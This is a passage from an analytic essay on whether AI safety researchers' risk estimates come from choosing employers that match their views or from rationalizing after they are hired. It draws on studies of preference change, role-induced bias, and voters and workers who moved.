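The experimenters also placed one job in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which was which. Most students chose the job with the better location: 92% chose Splendor when it was in the fun area, and 72% chose Bonnie's Best when Splendor was in the dull one. After choosing, the students also rated the other features of their chosen job more favorably than they had at the start, and those of the rejected job less favorably. The location gave them no reason to change those ratings, such as how much they minded a long commute.

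A second experiment, with another 80 students, left out the locations and delayed the decision. The experimenters told the students to wait before choosing, saying that a corporation might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, the students rated the features again, and only then said which job they were leaning towards. On a scale where lower scores favored Bonnie's Best, the students who eventually chose it started at −0.07, moved to −0.22 while waiting, and reached −0.27 after the final decision. About three quarters of their shift came before they had committed to a job.

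The figure for students who chose Splendor hardly changed, going from 0.06 to 0.07 and then 0.11, and the change could be due to chance. The experiment's evidence for an early shift therefore comes from the 40 students who chose Bonnie's Best, none of whom was going to work there.

The shifts were also smaller than those Simon and Holyoak had found in earlier studies of legal decisions. Simon and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the legal arguments were more abstract and ambiguous, whereas people can't persuade themselves to prefer a lower salary. Arguments about AI risk are much more like the legal arguments. If they are right, people may change a risk estimate more easily than an opinion about office space.

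A study of real job seekers also suggests that preferences shift early. Sheridan, Richards and Slocum (1975), whose work Shumway describes, followed nursing graduates through five months of job hunting and asked them after every interview whether they could already name the job they would accept. Nearly all the nurses had settled on their eventual job between one and 18 weeks before formally accepting it. The value they placed on different features of a job changed between the start of the search and this private decision, then did not change again before the formal acceptance. Early favorites can also affect how job seekers treat what they learn next. Swider, a researcher interviewed in the University of Florida's *Trying to choose which job you should take*, says that people use biased information to confirm what they already think.

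A change of mind before the contract is signed therefore doesn't prove sorting. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 30% in January, has an exciting conversation with a lab in February, says 20% in March and signs in April. The estimate fell before the researcher took the job, as sorting predicts, but it may have fallen because the researcher had wanted the job since February. The March figure therefore can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The January figure is more useful, if the researcher wasn't already hoping for the job. Judging by the nurses, even an estimate made four months before signing might be too late.

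### A flaw in the classic experiments

Most of the evidence that choices change preferences comes from a method Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as household appliances or art prints. The experimenter then picks two that a participant rated about equally and asks the participant to choose one. The participant then rates everything again. Dozens of studies found that the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's rating fell. Psychologists call this widening gap *spread*, and for half a century they took it as evidence that people justify their choices.

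Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the method can produce a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected items even if nobody's preferences change. Because ratings are imprecise, a person who gives two items the same rating usually still prefers one, and tends to choose it. The second ratings then tend to agree with the choice because both reflect that earlier preference.

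Suppose 100 researchers each rate a lab job and a nonprofit job 6 out of 10. For 50 of them, their true preferences are 7 for the lab job and 5 for the nonprofit job, and for the other 50 the numbers are reversed. These preferences never change. When the researchers choose, 80% pick the job they prefer and the rest pick the other by mistake, perhaps because they are tired.

Fifty people then choose the lab, of whom 40 prefer it and 10 prefer the nonprofit. When all of them rate the jobs again, suppose that the errors in the ratings cancel out on average. They didn't cancel the first time because the experimenter deliberately picked people whose two ratings were equal. Those who chose the lab now give it an average rating of (40 × 7 + 10 × 5) / 50, or 6.6, and give the nonprofit (40 × 5 + 10 × 7) / 50, or 5.4. The chosen job has gained 0.6 points and the rejected job has lost 0.6, for a spread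 of 1.2. The fifty who chose the nonprofit produce the same spread in the other direction. An experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Chen and Risen give another example, based on an experiment with four-year-olds and monkeys. Suppose a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, chooses the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. The original experimenters expected half the children to pick the rejected item unless the first choice had changed their preferences. But three items can be ranked in six ways, and only three put the apple above the banana: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The banana beats the cherry in only one of these. So if preferences are stable, about a third of the children should pick the rejected item, and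 37% did.

They also tested the argument with 80 people at the University of Chicago, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, as in Brehm's method. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected either ranking. The second group still showed spread, because the print they later chose had moved up between the rankings and the one they later rejected had moved down.

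Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that Brehm's method will always produce spread when preferences are stable, provided that ratings and choices reflect those preferences imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong by building a model that satisfies all of its assumptions but in which spread can be zero or even negative. The claim does hold when the first two ratings are equal, as in the example of the 100 researchers. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the method is flawed, because it can produce spread without any change in preferences. But they don't think the old results are worthless, because a bias that doesn't always run in one direction is unlikely to explain decades of results that nearly all point the same way.

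The studies of job seekers have a similar problem. Vroom's graduates and Lawler's accountants learned more between first giving ratings and choosing, so their choices reflected information the first ratings lacked. Simon and colleagues avoided the exact flaw by giving every student the same two offers, rather than picking pairs the student had rated equally. Even so, a passing mood could have affected both the students' choices and the ratings they gave a few minutes later.

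Records of risk estimates can mislead in the same way, because the estimates can swing with mood. A researcher who usually puts the risk at about 15% might say 30% on a gloomy day, join a lab six months later, and then say 15%. The record would show the estimate halving after the job change, even though the researcher's usual view, which led them to the lab, never changed. Several estimates from before the job would reveal this, but with only one, readers could easily mistake the drop for a real change of view.

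### Experiments that avoid the flaw

Researchers can avoid the problem by making sure that a participant's real preferences don't determine which item counts as chosen. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) led participants to believe that they were choosing between holiday destinations, when the experimenters had set the outcomes in advance. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had rejected did not fall in the same way.

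Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had people make real choices between paired items. The experimenter randomly picked one item to be chosen and another to be rejected, then paired the first with something the participant disliked and the second with something the participant loved, so that the participant's own taste would lead to the intended choices. They too found that choosing changed preferences.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. They explained why they preferred the face in their hand, rated both faces, and later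 chose between the same pairs again, this time with no tricks.

Without a swap, participants chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time, or 44% if they hadn't noticed the swap, and otherwise chose the face they had first rejected. When participants rated the faces one by one at the end, the average gap between their original choice and the other face was 1.2 points for unswapped pairs and only 0.2 for swapped pairs. Because the experimenters assigned the swaps at random, pre-existing preferences can't explain the difference. But the choice alone may not have caused it, since participants had also defended the new face out loud.

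Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies that corrected for Chen and Risen's problem, with about 2,200 participants. On average, choosing shifted preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. So the classic finding seems real, although studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which may have inflated the average.

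A different kind of experiment gives less support to dissonance theory. In *induced compliance*, people write an essay in favor of something they oppose. Some feel free to refuse, and others are simply told to write it. According to the theory, the first group should change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, and the two groups ended up with similar views. However, both groups were more favorable to the position they had defended than people who had written about something neutral.

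Writing the arguments apparently changed people's views a little, but feeling responsible for the decision to write them made no detectable difference. This suggests that people's views on risk could drift after they take a job even if they feel little need to justify the choice. Safety researchers at labs explain their company's approach to applicants, journalists and worried friends, and staff at campaigning nonprofits write about the danger for a living. Both might come to believe their own arguments more strongly by repeating them, including those who never felt bad about taking the job.

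### How much drift to expect

Suppose that taking a job moves someone's risk estimate by the same 0.4 standard deviations, in the direction that suits the employer, and that estimates in the field have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A lab researcher's estimate would then fall by 10 points and a campaigner's would rise by 10, creating a gap of 20 points. In the 2021 survey, the averages at MIRI and OpenAI were 59 points apart. On these assumptions, rationalization would account for about a third of that gap, and sorting and learning would have to account for the rest.

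This calculation is very loose, because the standard deviation is invented and almost all of the experiments measured how much people *liked* something, such as a snack or a holiday. Someone who decides that they love the holiday they chose isn't mistaken about any fact, but someone who lowers a risk estimate to suit a job may be. People may find it harder to change their beliefs about facts than their tastes, and experiments that assign people a side to argue test this more directly. However, the effect could be larger for jobs than for snacks, because a job is a much bigger commitment. It lasts for years, brings colleagues and sometimes a lot of money, and has to be defended to other people.

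It is reasonable to start by assuming that some rationalization is common and that its effect is usually modest. If a researcher's risk estimate fell from 20% to 14% after they joined a lab, that would be unremarkable even if they had learned nothing there. A fall from 80% to 10% would be far larger than we would expect from choice alone, given these experiments, so it would make sense to look for another cause, such as new evidence, years of one-sided conversation or a badly measured first estimate. The same applies to a rise from 10% to 80% at a nonprofit.

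### What people's own accounts are worth

Asking researchers whether they chose their employer because of a risk estimate may not produce a reliable answer. In the original face experiment, which Johansson and colleagues ran in 2005, participants readily gave reasons for choices they had never made. They weren't lying, since most hadn't noticed anything wrong. The same research group found similar results for opinions on heated political issues and for voting intentions a week before a national election.

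The experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation isn't enough to establish that the stated reasons produced the choice. They don't show that people's explanations are always invented, and choosing an employer differs from choosing a face. Participants looked at each pair of faces for four seconds and were then misled about which one they had chosen, while a researcher may spend months comparing two employers and knows which one they joined.

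People are also poor judges of whether their reasons have changed. *Positive illusions of preference consistency* (Wells and Iyengar, 2005) followed job-hunting students from 11 American colleges and universities. In the autumn, 548 students listed up to ten features of their ideal job, and many did so again in February and May. In May, they also rated how far they agreed that their preferences had stayed the same. The average answer was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, indicating slight agreement.

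Their lists had changed a great deal. Wells and Iyengar divided the number of features that appeared on both the autumn and May lists by the number of different features on the two lists combined, and the average was 26%. This figure makes the turnover sound greater than it was, because someone who lists five features each time and repeats two of them scores 2/8, or 25%, even though 40% of the original list has survived. People may also forget to mention something they still care about. More importantly, students who felt their preferences were stable had lists that were hardly more stable than anyone else's, with a correlation close to zero.

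Students who felt their preferences had been stable were also happier with the job they accepted, whether or not their lists had changed. Wells and Iyengar think this illusion of stability protects people from the discomfort of noticing that they have wavered. A safety researcher who says "I have always thought the risk was around 10%" may therefore be sincere but wrong about what they thought three years ago.

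Some people report that they rationalized. The best-known example in AI is the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he says. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real at all, were remote, and that other people would find solutions in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer dismiss the warnings this way, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

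If this account is right, Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, rationalized for years to protect work he loved, even though he was a university professor with no lab salary or lab stock. The same motive could affect safety researchers at any employer, including those who have turned down large salaries. Few scientists would enjoy telling their former students that they had ignored a danger because it was inconvenient, which makes the account more believable.

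But Bengio is describing his past state of mind from several years later, and the description suits his present position. He now runs LawZero, a safety nonprofit to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, and the statement urges lab researchers to leave and join efforts like his. Readers at labs are more likely to question their own reasons if he says his were self-deception than if he says he made an honest mistake. He also writes that ChatGPT made him realize AI was much further along than he had assumed. That is a good reason to raise a risk estimate, so someone who had weighed the evidence fairly throughout might have changed their mind in the same month.

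Confessions are also an unreliable measure of how common rationalization is. People who are still rationalizing don't know it, so they can't report it, and those who stop may prefer to remember that the evidence changed. Others may judge themselves too harshly and call an honest mistake rationalization. What Bengio wrote about AI risk before ChatGPT would be better evidence of what he believed then than anything he says now.

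## Whether the estimate came before the job

If a researcher gave the same risk estimate before and after taking a job, the job probably didn't produce it. Estimates that predate the job are therefore some of the best evidence that researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, but it matters how old they are. An estimate given the week before a final interview may already reflect a wish to get the job, which is less of a concern with one from a blog post written in graduate school.

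### Five periods

A researcher's risk estimate might date from any of five periods: before any contact with the employer, during the application, between the offer and the first day, during the first year of work, or after the researcher's equity has *vested*. Equity has vested when the shares a company promised as pay belong to the researcher, who can then quit and keep them. Nonprofits don't hand out shares, so for their staff the last period is the later years of the job.

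| When the researcher gave the estimate | What sorting predicts | What rationalization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before any contact | It is close to the later estimate and already makes this kind of employer look like the right choice | It has little to do with where the researcher ends up |
| While applying | It doesn't move in any particular direction | It starts moving towards a figure that would justify the job |
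| Between offer and start | It stays put, though a change might lead the researcher to decline | It moves further as the researcher turns down alternatives and explains the decision to friends |
| In the first year | It moves with public news, as it would anywhere | It settles at a convenient level, and the researcher collects reasons for it |
| After equity vests | Vesting makes no difference | It may move back, because quitting now costs less |

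Suppose two researchers at the same lab both put the risk at 10% today, but before either had any contact with the lab, one wrote 12% and the other wrote 45%. The 12% fits well with the idea that researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, while the 45% counts against that being the whole explanation. It doesn't establish that the second researcher revised the estimate to fit the job, since they may have learned something in the meantime or been unusually pessimistic when they wrote 45%.

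An unchanged estimate can also be a rationalization if the evidence has changed. If the news of the past few years should have raised a fair-minded person's estimate from 12% to 25%, a researcher who still says 10% may be keeping the estimate low to suit their employer. We can check this by looking at how estimates changed among people who started at about 12% and went to work elsewhere.

Rejected applicants would make another useful comparison. If wanting a lab job lowers people's risk estimates, the estimates of both successful and unsuccessful applicants should fall while they are applying, and those of the unsuccessful applicants should rise again once they give up on the job. If people instead choose employers by their existing estimates, we would expect neither change. The comparison would also work for applicants to a nonprofit that campaigns against AI development, with the directions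 reversed.

Vesting is a less clear test. An employee who quits before the shares vest forfeits them, so the financial reason to stay is strong. After vesting, the employee can leave with the shares but still has a financial interest in the company's success until selling them.

### Learning which side you are on

Experimenters can't change when a researcher receives a job offer, but they can do something similar on a small scale. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit and varied only when the negotiators learned which side they were on.

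The economist David Autor describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony, taken from a real Texas case, about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. They wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the award. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with $1 of real money for every $10,000 in the case, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and they paid more in fees.

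Some participants learned their side first, then read the testimony, made their guesses and negotiated. The others read the testimony and made their guesses before learning their side, which they found out just before negotiating. According to a review of such experiments in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele's *Self-Persuasion* (2021), learning the side first widened the gap between the two parties' guesses of the judge's award by about $25,500, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000. These are large effects, around one standard deviation each, in a case where the judge awarded only $30,560.

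Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and largely reproduced its results, including more failed negotiations when people knew their side from the start. The effects on judgment were smaller than in the original, at 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations.

Autor says the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. If that is right, a researcher who worked through the arguments about AI risk before thinking about employers has some protection from the bias, and much more than someone who trained in another field, joined a lab, and first read those arguments as an employee.

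Money can have the same effect as a side in a lawsuit. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues asked people to advise a client on two investments, one of which would earn the adviser a commission. Some advisers learned about the commission before assessing the investments and others learned afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report that in this experiment, which had 900 online participants, learning about the commission first made advisers 34 percentage points more likely to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid it. Advisers had no financial reason to report that belief accurately, so some may have been defending their advice instead of saying what they thought.

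### Lawyers and debaters with random sides

Lawyers tend to be too confident in their clients' cases. They may choose work on the side they already believe in, or come to believe in the side they work for, and safety researchers' risk estimates could fit their employers for the same two reasons. Eigen and Listokin (2012) point out in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* that lawyers often choose their area of law, which side of it to work on, their firm and their clients. A lawyer who defends companies may therefore have believed in the companies' side before taking the job.

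To study people who had not chosen their side, Eigen and Listokin looked at moot courts, in which law students argue practice cases for a side assigned at random. After typically spending more than 30 hours on a case, students at four American law schools overwhelmingly concluded that the law favoured their assigned side.

Being assigned a side can bias people's predictions in less than an hour. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students worked through a real insider trading case in groups of three. One student spoke for the government, one spoke for the defendant, and one played a judge. Afterwards, 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's advocates and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had known their roles for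 40 minutes or less, and one class that had known for five days was about as biased as the others.

The 30-point gap is an average, and Spamann notes that it would also appear if 70% of students were completely unbiased. So from a result like this we can infer that jobs probably influence some researchers, but not whether a job influenced a particular one.

In two of the classes, half the students saw a message reminding them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" and not as an advocate. The message made no detectable difference to the gap. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked negotiators in the motorcycle case to write down the weaknesses in their own position, and this reduced the bias. A researcher about to apply to a lab might therefore get more from writing out the best case against working there than from resolving to be objective.

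Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for the students' bias because earlier work found that such bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour it. People may instead build a coherent story around the side they were given and then find it convincing. In a safety researcher this would be drift but not quite rationalization, because the researcher need not want to justify the job. The experiments on timing can show that a role changes beliefs, but not why.

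The study most like real working life involved competitive debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 of them, from 58 countries, at four international tournaments. Debaters learn the topic and their side, prepare for 15 minutes, and then argue for about an hour. The researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual claims were true, each of which would help one side. For a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, one claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the border-free Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

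At the start of the debating tournament, people who would later argue for and against the motions held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe factual claims that favored its position. They also differed by 6 points on how likely their side was to win the parallel debates in other rooms, which did not depend on their own skill. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gap on facts was 5 points and the gap on winning was 8. Much of the factual gap remained the next day.

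Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap on facts was 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but experience didn't help with predictions of who would win. The effect also varied a lot by topic, so the figure for AI risk may not be 7 points.

### From fifteen minutes to several years

The factual gap among debaters was about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed averaged 0.87 standard deviations. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as guessed earlier, the debaters' gap would put AI labs and outside organisations about 7 points apart, and the laboratory average would put them about 22 points apart. Both are far below the 59-point gap between OpenAI and MIRI in the 2021 survey, so if drift explains that gap, drift over a career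 must be much larger than the short-term effects in these studies.

A job might bias people more than an assigned side in a debate does, because it lasts for years, comes with friends and a salary, and keeps giving them reasons to argue for it. But Spamann's students were no more biased after five days than after half an hour, which suggests that much of the effect of taking a side is immediate, though five days is still very short. Debaters may also argue opposite sides of similar policies from one day to the next, whereas a safety researcher usually stays on one side.

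One result from the tournaments casts doubt on the idea that an early estimate protects people. Debaters' political leanings, like their assigned sides, affected their factual beliefs. The political gap shrank from about 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 points afterward, while the gap due to assigned side shrank much less. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for their side, and debaters often had to argue against their own politics. If careers work like this, what a researcher believed on arrival could fade while each week's work reinforces the view that goes with the job.

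The negotiators who judged the lawsuit before learning which side they were on had already read all the evidence, but AI researchers keep seeing new evidence after they take a job. Someone who formed an estimate in 2018 and joined a lab in 2021 has read about every model since ChatGPT as an employee. From the early estimate, we can learn how that person judged the evidence of 2018 without a lab job, but not how they would have judged the evidence of 2026 without one.

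### Pressure before there is an offer

Jay Bailey's application to Google DeepMind belongs to the second period, when a researcher wants a job but doesn't have it. He promised to give away any extra pay from a frontier lab, and his gut interest in the lab job faded almost immediately.

This case is useful because of the order of events. In *Bribing the Self*, advisers who knew about a commission judged the investments differently. Bailey did roughly the reverse. He had been judging a job with the extra money attached, then took the money away and judged the job again. The work was the same, and his view of AI risk presumably was too. He also had a strong alternative, because he thought he was very likely to join Australia's AI safety institute and was waiting for a security clearance.

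Before making the promise, Bailey had warned himself that incentives affect people who think they are immune, and that most safety researchers who join labs probably think they are immune. He still couldn't feel the money influencing him, and could detect this only by comparing how the job appealed to him before and after the promise. His case is a bit like that of Spamann's law students, who stayed biased when reminded to be neutral.

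Bailey doesn't report that his risk estimate changed, but his account shows how it could. He holds that the harder alignment is, the less valuable it is to work at a frontier lab, but wanting to work at one could also affect how hard someone thinks alignment is. Someone who already wants the lab job will be pleased to learn that alignment is easier than they thought, and may look a little harder for evidence of it. By the time they give an estimate in the interview, the prospect of the money could already have influenced it, even though nobody has paid them anything.

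The promise doesn't remove all the pressure, because it does nothing about status, which Bailey also mentions as a pull towards labs. One reader pointed out that the donations could be a good argument for taking the job if they would fund safety projects that had no other source of money. Bailey had already written that the money could do a lot of good if he donated it, but that this good was too abstract to move him the way a large salary does. For him, at least, the promise seems to have removed most of the temptation but not the argument for taking the job.

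A lab or a research group could test this properly by asking applicants for their risk estimates, asking a random half of them to make a promise like Bailey's, and then asking everyone for their estimates again. If estimates rose among the people who had promised, the pay had probably been lowering them. Applicants who refused to promise would complicate the result.

### What early warnings rule out

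Alexander uses timing to defend AI company leaders against the charge that they invented the danger to help their companies. His main example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Alexander says that in 2013 Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. The evidence is a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a strategy conversation between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people interested in AI safety.

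This 2013 evidence against the cynics is about as strong as it could be, because Anthropic did not yet exist and nobody could have been trying to raise its stock price. It also rules out the more sympathetic explanation that Amodei sincerely decided AI was dangerous enough to need careful people like him only after he came to run an AI company, when that belief was convenient.

Alexander also cites a podcast interview from July 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. Amodei said that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He hoped that organisations working on AI could cooperate, including those that joined later once they saw how powerful it was. Because Amodei already had a job at a frontier lab, the interview is an early record only in relation to his later move to Anthropic. It is good evidence that his interest in cooperation between labs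 predates his recent calls to slow AI development.

Even if all of this is true, Amodei's job could still have shaped his present views. Someone who was worried in 2013 could have put the risk at 5% or at 60%. Someone who went from 60% to 15% while running a lab would have been issuing warnings throughout, and Alexander's argument would apply to them just as well.

Amodei's early concern also doesn't show that he already believed in building frontier AI as a response to the danger. Yudkowsky took part in the same 2013 conversation and went on arguing that nobody should build such systems. Two people can share a fear and draw opposite conclusions about where to work, so we can't use a record of the fear to date either man's conclusion.

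In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs. In a New Yorker passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Someone who watched this might reasonably conclude that cooperation was failing and that the world needed a more careful competitor. Amodei could have reached that conclusion honestly, but it would also have been very convenient for an ambitious person who wanted to run a lab. To tell which explanation is right, it would help to know what he thought about starting a new lab before he had a realistic chance to do it.

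### Working on the problem before it paid

Joe Benton makes a similar argument about Evan Hubinger, a less famous researcher who managed him at Anthropic and who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that Hubinger is sincere and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from large language models.

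Benton is a fairly good witness. He worked under Hubinger, and because he has just left the company to scrutinise the industry, he has little reason to flatter its staff. He does have some reason to stress how frightened they are, because that strengthens his case for outside oversight. His point about timing is still easy to believe, and if he is right, Hubinger is very unlikely to have taken up AI safety for Anthropic's stock.

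An early start shows when a person began the work, but the figure of more than 10% is from 2026. Someone could have started working on AI safety in 2017 with an estimate of 2%, because even a small chance of extinction seemed worth a career, or with an estimate of 50%. An early start only rules out that the person thought the risk negligible and did the work for money, because the money wasn't there at the time.

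Early work can also give people a stake in an organisation even when it pays little, at outside organisations as much as at labs. Suppose a student volunteers for a group that warns about AI, makes most of their friends there, and later takes a paid job with it. Their risk estimate of 70% may predate the salary by years and still come from the group, so the useful estimate is the one from before they volunteered.

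The best record would therefore include a risk estimate and an opinion about what kind of work someone with that estimate should do, both dated before the person was considering such work. Joe Carlsmith, who published his views on AI risk long before joining Anthropic, comes closer to this than Amodei or Hubinger does on the evidence Alexander and Benton offer.

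## What happens to estimates when researchers change employer

To tell whether a new job changed a researcher's risk estimates, we need estimates from before and after the move, and some idea of how they would have changed without it.

In a 2023 forum discussion, someone listed several alignment researchers who thought disaster was likely. Another commenter replied that these people had always worked on alignment, and compared their pessimism to most theologians' belief in God. The commenter would have been more impressed by someone who had switched from making AI more capable to making it safe. People who change employers are similarly useful because the person stays the same while the surroundings change.

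### How the comparison works

Suppose safety researchers at a nonprofit estimate the risk at 35% on average, and those at a lab estimate it at 15%. One of the nonprofit's researchers answers 34%, 36% and 35% in three yearly surveys, joins the lab, and then answers 30%, 27% and 24% in the next three. By the third year at the lab, the researcher's estimate has fallen 11 points from the pre-move average of 35%.

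Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Suppose that similar colleagues who stayed at the nonprofit went from 35% to 32% over the same years, because the public news about alignment was good. Subtracting their 3-point fall leaves 8 points that the news doesn't explain. Estimates at the two workplaces started 20 points apart, so the researcher has closed 40% of the gap.

Repeating the calculation for people who leave labs is a check on the result. If working at a lab caused the 8-point fall, the estimates of researchers who move from labs to nonprofits should rise by a similar amount, compared with those of colleagues who stay. If their estimates fall too, the cause is more likely to be something about changing jobs, or about the kind of person who changes jobs. However, researchers who lowered their estimates because of convincing evidence they saw inside a lab needn't raise them when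 they leave, since they still know that evidence.

Sorting and drift also predict different timing. In these invented figures, which already leave out the effect of public news, each researcher moves to a lab between the third and fourth columns:

| Explanation | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | 1 year after | 2 years after | 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 35% | 28% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
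| Drift | 35% | 35% | 35% | 31% | 29% | 27% |

The first researcher became more optimistic, moved to a lab because of it, and then stopped revising their risk estimate. The second revised their estimate only after joining a lab, and by a larger amount each year.

### Changes that only look like drift

If we had only the first and last columns, the sorting row would look like the stronger case of drift, because the estimate falls further in that row. Relying on a single estimate from years before the move is therefore risky, even though the new job can't have influenced it. We need that estimate and several later ones.

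Relying on a single estimate from just before the move is also risky, because the researcher may have been unusually hopeful or gloomy that week. Averaging several earlier estimates mostly fixes this.

Subtracting the change in estimates among researchers who kept the same employer removes the effect of shared news only if everyone gets the news at the same time. Lab staff may see a new model in March that the public sees in September. The estimates of a researcher who has just joined the lab would then appear to move away from those of former colleagues for six months, until the colleagues saw the model and made the same revision.

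Departures can also make an employer's influence on estimates look larger than it is. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2019), a study of campaign donations, reports that employees whose donations don't match their chief executive's politics are more likely to leave. Suppose a lab hires ten people who all say 30%. Five lower their estimates to 15%, and the other five never change theirs and quit. A survey of the remaining staff would show an average fall of 15 points, but the average across all ten is 7.5 points. The survey therefore needs to include people who have left.

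### Voters who moved between states

Political scientists have much better data on this kind of question than anyone has on AI researchers. American states differ a lot in turnout and party preference, which could be because states influence their residents or because different people live in them. To separate these explanations, *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (Cantoni and Pons, 2022) follows most of the country's voting-age population through the six general elections from 2008 to 2018, including 14.3 million people who moved to another state exactly once.

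They modelled each person's behaviour at each election as a sum:

*behaviour = person + state + election + time since moving + chance*

The person's part is fixed and can take any value, so it doesn't matter if Democrats tend to choose Democratic states. The election part covers national news. The part for time since moving covers effects that are the same wherever people go, such as the trouble of registering again. The state's part is what remains. It can be estimated only from people who move, because the state's effect can't be separated from the person's for people who stay in one state.

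The share of adults registered as Democrats was 14.2 percentage points higher in the 15 states where it was highest than in the 15 where it was lowest. Cantoni and Pons attributed 4.1 points of that gap (29%) to the states and the rest to the people, based on how people changed when they moved. For turnout, they attributed 37% of the gap to the states.

Movers' turnout didn't shift towards that of their future state before they left. It jumped by about 40% of the gap between the two states at the first election after the move and stayed there. Cantoni and Pons think election rules and close races explain most of this, since the influence of new neighbours would take longer. Party registration changed more gradually, which fits the influence of neighbours better.

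The timing of a change in a researcher's risk estimate might also help identify its cause. If the stated estimate jumped in the first month at a lab, we might suspect a communications policy, or confidential results that the lab shows to new staff. A slow change over several years would look more like the influence of colleagues.

Even this huge dataset has some of these problems. People who moved to more Republican states had already started to become Republicans before they went, although the change after the move was much larger. For moves between counties in the same state, turnout had already moved toward the new county's average before people arrived, so the small change afterwards may just be the end of that trend. Cantoni and Pons also can't directly rule out a sudden change that coincides with the move. If someone became a conservative in the month they left for Texas, Cantoni and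 Pons would count the change as an effect of Texas.

### Workers who changed jobs

Data on coworkers' politics offer a closer comparison to changing employers than moves between states do. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) matched LinkedIn profiles to voter records for 34.5 million Americans. It found that a Democrat's or Republican's coworker was 10% more likely to share their party than a person drawn at random from the local population.

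To find the cause, the study looked at about 1.1 million people who changed jobs once between 2013 and 2021. Suppose one person moved from company A to company B in 2015, and another made the same move in 2017. In 2016, the second person hadn't started at company B yet, so any resemblance between their party registration and that of its staff must come from selection, meaning that certain kinds of people go to certain companies. The first person already worked there. If their registration resembles the staff's more closely, the extra resemblance is the effect of the workplace.

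The workplace accounted for about 22% of the resemblance overall. It accounted for about 40% among people who had not been registered as Democrats or Republicans in 2012, but Chinoy and Koenen detected no effect among those who had already registered with one of the parties.

| Study | What it measured | Place or employer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantoni and Pons | Turnout | 37% | 63% |
| Cantoni and Pons | Registered as a Democrat | 29% | 71% |
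| Cantoni and Pons | Registered as a Republican | 22% | 78% |
| Chinoy and Koenen | Party, all job changers | 22% | 78% |
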